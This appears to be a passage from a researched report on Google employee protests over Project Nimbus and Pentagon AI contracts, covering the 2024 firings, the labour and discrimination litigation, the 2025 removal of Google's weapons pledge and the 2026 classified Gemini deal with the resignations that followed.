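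One reported term of the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel used their products, even if that use broke their ordinary terms of service. This is stricter than a ban on switching the service off. In September 2025 Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Under the reported terms, Google could not do the same without breaching its contract.

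The other demand concerned foreign courts, which can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. *Google & Amazon agreed to 'stringent & unorthodox controls' in Project Nimbus* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a "winking mechanism" for getting around such an order. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum that matched the telephone code of the country concerned. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). Google and Amazon both denied that they would evade a lawful order, and no public evidence shows that either has sent such a payment.

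### Google's assurance and the evidence of military use

In a 2024 statement to *Time* magazine, quoted by Breese, Google said its work for Israel was "not directed at" the secret or very sensitive military computing that weapons programs and spy agencies need. Google has said that the contract is for ministries such as finance, health, transportation and education, and that they must follow Google's terms of service.

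Biddle (2024) reported in *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* that Israel's Ministry of Defense and armed forces both use Nimbus, and that the government required two state-owned weapons manufacturers to buy their cloud services through it. *Time* obtained a draft contract from March 2024 under which Google would bill the Defense Ministry more than $1 million for consulting. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on internal documents showing that, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Google staff had pushed to meet the ministry's requests for more access to the company's AI tools. One employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon.

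Google's wording is consistent with most of this. "Not directed at" describes the company's intent, and a defense ministry also runs payrolls and hospitals. The reference to terms of service is harder to defend, because the leaked contract reportedly bars Google from enforcing them against Israel.

Nobody has publicly linked a particular Google service to a particular strike, or to the systems the Israeli military has used to choose targets in Gaza. The closest evidence is from 2024, when the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited Nimbus with "phenomenal things" in the fighting, and an army colonel said that commercial clouds had helped operations once the army's own servers became overloaded. Neither explained what Google, as opposed to its competitors, had contributed. It seems well established that the military uses Google's cloud, and some of that use probably supports the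 war, but how directly is unknown. Google may not know either, since cloud providers usually cannot see what customers do with their data.

### No Tech for Apartheid

The campaign became public in October 2021, when Google and Amazon employees published a letter in the *Guardian*. They said more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, and they withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They called on both companies to leave Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military, arguing that the technology would extend the surveillance of Palestinians. The advocacy groups Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change supported them.

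These numbers were small compared with the roughly 4,000 employees who had signed the Maven letter. Employees had seen Google fire organizers in 2019, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict divided the staff more than Project Maven's drone video analysis had. Both probably reduced participation, though it is hard to say by how much.

Ariel Koren, a marketing manager for Google's education products, was the campaign's best-known member. In November 2021 Google told her to move to Brazil within 17 business days or lose her position. She called this retaliation, and several hundred colleagues signed a petition supporting her. Google denied retaliating, and the NLRB investigated and dismissed her complaint. She resigned in August 2022, and on September 8 protesters gathered outside the companies' offices in San Francisco and other US cities.

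The war in Gaza made the dispute more bitter. Joelle Skaf, a senior software engineer, had asked in 2021 whether Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. Her account of what followed appears in a court opinion excerpted by Reason, and consists of lawsuit allegations that Google has not had to answer at trial. Five days after the Hamas attack, Google's internal moderators advised employees to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. In December Skaf reported a message reading "Israel will prevail", and the moderators left it up, apparently because it predated the guidance. She then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", and they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. In March 2024 the *Daily Wire*, a conservative news site, published her name, workplace and profile picture along with screenshots of her internal posts.

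On March 4, 2024, Eddie Hatfield, a Google Cloud software engineer, interrupted a talk in New York by Barak Regev, the head of Google's business in Israel, by shouting that he refused to build technology that powered genocide or surveillance. Google fired him three days later for disrupting an official event. Organizers began planning the sit-ins later that month.

### April 16, 2024

Employees protested at Google's offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle. They demanded that Google cancel Nimbus, act on the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, and address what they called a mental health crisis among staff caused by the contract. The last two demands got much less press than the first, but the legal cases now depend on them.

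In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen people entered the empty, unlocked sixth-floor office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They taped a banner with a demand that he drop Nimbus inside the window, along with signs reading "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military". Security told them they no longer had access to the building and asked them to move to a fourth-floor common area. About ten left immediately, while the other five stayed and read their demands on a livestream. Around 3:30 p.m. security put the five on leave and gave them until 5:30 to go, and after they refused again at 7:00 the police arrested them, according to the judge's account in Legal Newsline. In New York, protesters handed out leaflets and gave speeches on the tenth floor, and police arrested four who would not leave. The sit-ins lasted about ten hours.

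Google fired 28 people the next day. Chris Rackow, its head of global security, told staff that protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues. A day later Pichai wrote to employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". In the following week Google fired more than 20 others, bringing the total to about 50 by No Tech for Apartheid's count.

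The campaign said some of those fired were bystanders who took no part. Google replied that it had checked every case and that each person had been "personally and definitively involved" in disruptive activity inside its buildings. It has not published the evidence. Police arrested nine people and Google fired more than five times as many, so refusing to leave cannot explain most of the firings. Google's case against the others depends on what they did before security told them to leave, which the two sides dispute.

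Google had treated earlier protesters less harshly. Thousands of employees signed the Maven letter in 2018 and kept their jobs, though signing a letter is less disruptive than occupying an office. Employees also held a sit-in in May 2019, over the treatment of the Walkout's organizers, without mass dismissals. No Tech for Apartheid survived the 2024 firings, and in June 2026 it helped organize a walkout during the Google chief executive's speech to Stanford graduates, according to *Stanford Graduates Walk Out on Google CEO's Speech* (LaChance, 2026).

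### The labor charge

A group of the fired workers filed a charge with the NLRB on April 29, 2024, alleging that Google had punished them for protected concerted activity. To win, they need to show that the sit-ins were about their interests as employees. The Supreme Court has interpreted that requirement broadly, but it held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that some activity is too loosely connected to those interests to be protected. The 2019 cases ended before a judge could rule on how that limit applies to protests about a customer.

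The most comparable case involves Microsoft, where employees started a petition in May 2024 against the company's cloud contracts with Israel. Months later, two of them invited all staff to a walkout, vigil and fundraiser on campus. Security told them to hold it on public property nearby, but they went ahead anyway and Microsoft fired them. In July 2026, the NLRB's lawyers advised that the firings were lawful (*Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). They concluded that the event's aims were to end the company's ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief. The petition included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, but the invitation linked to it only through a toolkit.

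The Microsoft employees also argued that doing business with Israel could hurt the company's reputation, then its profits, and so their own pay. The lawyers rejected this as too remote. They added that trying to change a company's products or general direction falls outside the law's protection even if it affects the company's finances. That reasoning would also leave much of the Maven letter unprotected, which warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

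The Google workers have a better case on this point. Two of the three demands they made at the protest concerned working conditions. Under a 2024 NLRB decision about a Home Depot employee who wore a Black Lives Matter message on a work apron, improving working conditions needs to be only one of a protest's aims. In response, Google can cite a federal appeals court's warning, which the NLRB's lawyers quoted, against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

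The protesters' methods are a more serious problem for their case. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that workers who seize an employer's property can lose the law's protection, however good their cause. The NLRB has since protected some short, peaceful stoppages on company premises, based on factors such as how long they lasted, whether they kept others from working and whether the employees had been told to leave. The nine who stayed until the police came are in the weakest position. Anyone who left when asked, or who was only watching, has a much stronger claim.

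OnLabor's *September 4, 2026* (2026) notes that the Microsoft advice does not bind the NLRB's members, and a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* thought that a board under another administration could decide differently. The advice still matters to the Google workers because it came from the office of the agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, and only the general counsel can bring a charge before the board. Carey also wants the board to overturn the Home Depot decision, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). In May 2026, two years after the workers filed their charge, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), the agency's public page for the case, still listed it as open and showed no document later than the charge.

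### The discrimination lawsuits

The other legal route is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, religion or national origin, or to punish employees for opposing such discrimination. It protects employees who object in a reasonable way to the harassment of Palestinian colleagues, but it does not cover opposition to Nimbus, because the Palestinians in Gaza whom the protesters were worried about do not work for Google.

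*Anderson v. Google*, a proposed class action, began in federal court in California in April 2025. Google asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the law does not protect employees who turn a workplace into a "raucous theatre" (Law360, *Anderson et al v. Google LLC*, 2025). On September 18, 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to dismiss the Title VII claims. She held that whether a protest was reasonable depends on the facts, and every case Google cited was decided at a later stage of litigation.

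Freeman narrowed the suit, HR Dive reported. She dismissed the claims under San Francisco's police code because California's employment law already covers the same ground, and the New York claims because none of the plaintiffs lived in New York or worked for Google there. The New York defect was easy to fix. The plaintiffs had already asked to add five people, according to an order issued three days earlier in *Anderson v. Google LLC* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Freeman let them amend the complaint.

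Skaf, whom Google fired the day after the sit-ins, sued separately in New York, alleging discrimination, wrongful termination and a harassment campaign by pro-Israel colleagues (Ynet, *Ex-Google staffer sues tech giant for alleged anti-Palestinian bias*). In July 2026 Judge Jesse Furman let her retaliation claims proceed and dismissed several of her other allegations (JNS, *Judge allows retaliation claims in ex-Google employee's lawsuit over Israel protest*, 2026).

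Her complaint also relies on a written report she made to Google's employee relations department on March 14, 2024, a month before the sit-in, about ethnic harassment and the publication of her details. She alleges that Google did nothing about the report and immediately dropped talks about a transfer that could have led to promotion. Reporting discrimination to that department is a much more conventional way to oppose it than occupying an office, and Google would find it hard to argue that the report was disruptive.

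Neither judge has found that Google broke the law. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Google can still win by showing that it fired people for disrupting its offices and would have done so whatever they were protesting. If the plaintiffs win, they could get money or their jobs back, but Title VII doesn't let courts make Google give up Nimbus.

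## Google's return to military work and what the protests changed

Google kept selling to the Pentagon after it left Maven. Because it had pledged not to build AI for weapons, for about six years it took work that it could describe as something else. It dropped the pledge in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Hundreds of employees objected, but unlike with Maven, Google went ahead.

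### Defense contracts under the AI Principles

In November 2019 Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told a conference in Washington that leaving Maven had been a decision about one contract and that Google wanted to do more work with the Pentagon. The first deals were small and fairly easy to defend. In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired Google Cloud to help protect its systems from cyberattacks. The unit also chose Google for a trial of software that helps military doctors diagnose cancer. Pichai had named cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare in 2018 as areas where Google would keep working with the military. The Navy tried Google's software for spotting rust on ships in drone photographs, which used technology similar to Maven's but did not involve finding people.

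In November 2020, the CIA awarded a cloud contract to Google and four other companies. This contract was harder to reconcile with Google's AI Principles. The agency's orders are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work complied with Google's rule on surveillance.

The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and planned to replace it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which would use several suppliers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google could do much of this work without breaching its AI principles. Kurian's claim was more plausible than it would have been for JEDI. Companies sharing a contract compete for separate orders and can leave some to their rivals, although Google alone would judge which orders were acceptable.

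In June 2022 Google set up a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell to US government bodies and schools. That December Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. By April 2024 the government had cleared an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for top-secret data. Google now had the air-gapped system and the certifications it had lacked for JEDI in 2018.

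### Maven after Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military and intelligence agencies, took over Maven. The program grew from a tool for labeling drone video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers find and track targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said it had helped identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The employees who signed the 2018 Maven letter had predicted that the military would extend the technology this way.

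In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, more than 80 times Google's original $15 million share. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* (2026) puts Palantir's Maven business at $13 billion, which may be a misplaced decimal point.

### The end of the pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It replaced the list with broader commitments to human oversight, to international law and human rights, and to proceeding only where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The 2018 principles had included a similar balancing test, but only for technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Large benefits can now justify building a weapon, which the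 2018 principles ruled out regardless of the benefits.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the post announcing the change. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said he was "very disappointed" and guessed that Google feared being treated badly by the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information.

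Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still weighed benefits against harms and respected international law. Alex Turner, who had resigned as a research scientist at DeepMind, rejected this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argued that the point of a principle is to bind people beforehand, so that they cannot abandon it once the benefits look large. Turner is right about the text of the principles. Hassabis's argument that the world had become more dangerous is stronger, but it supports working with democratic governments in general, which Google could have done while still refusing particular uses.

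### The letter of April 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled it a "supply-chain risk" and moved to stop military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting.

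Google employees began organizing before the company had signed a deal. In February, about 800 joined a letter supporting Anthropic, and about 250 petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that violated the limits Anthropic had set. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March.

The main letter reached Pichai on April 27. Its signatories asked him to refuse all classified work, because Google cannot see how a customer uses its models on an air-gapped network. They warned that harmful uses could therefore occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organizers replied that nobody could enforce it, since Pentagon policy bars outside companies from imposing controls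 on its AI systems (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). The employees also wanted Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and create a permanent ethics board with employee members (Quartz, 2026). The 2018 Dragonfly letter had contained a similar demand.

This argument is narrower than the Maven letter's, and in some ways stronger. The signatories did not have to define "warfare technology" or show that a particular product would kill anyone. But it also rules out classified work that few people would object to, such as translation or defending networks. One organizer said Google should reject classified work "for now". Turner thought the line was in the wrong place, but signed because he preferred it to no line.

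News organizations counted between 560 and just over 600 signatures on the day of delivery. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that there were about 1,000 by early May (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). More than 20 directors and vice presidents had signed. But only about half a percent of the workforce signed, compared with roughly 5 percent for the Maven letter in 2018, when the workforce was about half as large.

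Google signed the contract on the day the letter arrived, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* (2026), so the letter came too late to build pressure before the decision. The Maven protesters had months to do so before Google had to decide whether to renew that contract.

### What the contract allows

The agreement extends an existing contract worth up to $200 million. In it, both sides state that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not what Google's AI is meant for, and that it "should not" serve either purpose unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight. But Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The company must also help adjust its safety settings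 and filters when the government asks.

The restrictions probably do not bind the Pentagon. "Should not" states an expectation, and the reported terms do not define "appropriate" oversight or set any penalty. The wording can even be read as allowing domestic mass surveillance with human oversight. Limiting use to "lawful" purposes still leaves room for surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to include some guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its terms.

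Google defended the deal as ordinary access to its commercial models on standard industry terms. In a memo on April 28, Walker wrote that the company "proudly" worked with defense departments and had done classified work before, including on cybersecurity and diplomatic translation. He also pointed out that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems. A refusal by Google therefore might not keep AI out of the military, but Google's contribution could still matter, since the Pentagon presumably wanted Gemini because it was better or easier to use than the free alternatives.

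Google did turn down one military project that year, leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* (2026), though its official reason was a lack of resources. Google seems more willing to supply a general-purpose model without knowing its use than to build a system whose military use is obvious. Pichai drew a similar distinction in 2018 between general tools and "custom solutions". Under this approach Google avoids designing a weapon, but an employee who fears that Gemini will help choose targets gets little reassurance.

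### Resignations and the lifetime clause

Turner had spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page alternative that would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden AI profiling of people not already under investigation. A review body of senior staff would have advised on contracts, and any decision to override it would have appeared in a yearly report to the company's AI employees. Hassabis told him to have two policy executives assess the plan, but Turner never received an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would probably have rejected the terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the deal.

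Turner also criticized colleagues who stayed. Hassabis and Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They could answer that selling a general model without banning its use in such weapons is different from supporting the weapons. Turner thinks Google is still responsible even though it chose not to find out how the military uses the model.

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported his departure in June. Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to both Project Nimbus and the Pentagon contract, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. *Google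 DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human". The other was Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had argued in an essay that "trust is not governance".

The October resignations led British colleagues to check their contracts, where many found a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. In November Google said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had removed it for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported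 the change.

British law overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected whistleblowing disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to safety. A worker who only thinks a lawful military contract is wrong may not be protected. One employee said the clause worked by intimidation even "if it's not enforceable". If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it from the old contracts too.

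DeepMind staff in Britain have also tried to organize through the Communication Workers Union. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 percent of the DeepMind union members who voted in May backed a bid for recognition. They want to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. The vote covered only union members, so it does not show what most DeepMind employees think.

### Why employees had less leverage

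Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for the decline in protest. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Nolan said that companies now hope AI can replace engineers. People plausibly protest less when they fear losing their jobs, but the evidence is mostly employee testimony. The explanation also fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers, whom rival companies still compete to hire. Turner built his strategy on this difference, because he thought Google could ignore a hundred resignations but not Dean's. He found no sign that Dean had threatened to leave.

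Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter. Turner and a few friends still collected about 250 signatures in a day or two, after Turner posted about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel and contacted people who reacted with a heart. The closures probably made it harder to reach the rest of the company than people in the same division.

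Fear of punishment is easier to document. The Next Web reported that a third of the April signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Google had fired about 50 people over the Nimbus sit-ins two years earlier. The firings probably had some effect, but nobody has shown how many employees stayed silent because of them.

Google could also point to its competitors. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted similar terms, and Walker's memo cited the approaches of "other major AI labs". Yet Microsoft and Amazon were already working on Maven in 2018, when employees argued that Google should be different. Competition therefore gave management a better excuse, but does not by itself explain why Google accepted the terms this time.

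The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in its 2027 budget, far more than anything on offer in 2018. But Google's sales staff had already seen Maven as a route to a $10 billion cloud contract, which Google gave up. A $200 million contract is also tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $400 billion, so the money matters mainly because of what Google hopes to sell later.

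After the treatment of Anthropic, a company that turned down the Pentagon in 2026 risked losing other customers as well as the contract, which was all it would have lost in 2018. Google had other reasons to avoid a fight with the government, including antitrust cases. A federal judge later called the Anthropic designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not count on that when it signed. No executive has said that fear drove the decision, and fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had removed its weapons pledge a year before the dispute began. By 2026 management had spent years rebuilding its defense business and wanted this contract. The executives who faced the 2018 protests were less committed to military work, which probably mattered more than any single change in the workforce.

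### What the protests changed

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined six years of campaigns and found reasons for optimism about employee activism. He attributed the campaigns' success to a shared culture and to the bargaining power of scarce AI specialists, but warned that neither was certain to last. The Google dispute of 2026 is consistent with that warning, although AI specialists were still scarce.

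The workforce was always divided over military work. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed AI professionals at US companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian. The survey was small and predates the current contracts, but it suggests that people who did not sign petitions were less opposed than the petitions implied. It also helps explain why campaigns against a specific use, such as drone targeting, attracted more support than campaigns against working for a particular customer.

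In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan found that workers base their claim to a say over a technology on being subject to it, having made it, or knowing how it behaves. The 2026 signatories relied on the last of these when they wrote that "as people working on AI" they knew the systems make mistakes. That knowledge is a good reason to hear them on reliability, but it gives them less authority over whether a democratic government should use force.

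The best evidence that the protests had a lasting effect comes from the Pentagon, where some officials were still reluctant in March 2026 to rely on Google because it had left Maven, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Turner. The signatures of Google researchers on the brief for Anthropic added to their doubts. The drone-swarm withdrawal suggests that ethics reviews can still stop a project. Even the 2026 contract mentions the uses that employees feared most, but that wording is unenforceable, so the norm against them is weak. Anthropic's refusal, rather than pressure from Google's staff, did the most to make those limits a public issue.

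Others conclude that the protests only moved the work elsewhere. For Maven this is hard to dispute, since Palantir took over and the program expanded. But about seven years passed between the end of Google's Maven contract and its agreement to supply Gemini for classified operations. That delay had value for employees who did not want to help build targeting systems, even if the military got its software from someone else, though it may have made no difference to people living where the drones operated.

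In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that such protests harm national defense and that engineers who benefit from a country's protection owe it help with its defense. Palantir profited from Google's departure, which is a reason to look for independent evidence of the harm, but there is little. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the protest delayed Maven or whether the delay led to deaths, and the arrival of other contractors suggests that the damage was limited. A stronger objection is that a military that builds its plans around a supplier's software needs to know that the supplier will not leave. The Pentagon has since responded by signing with several AI companies at once, so that losing one would matter less.
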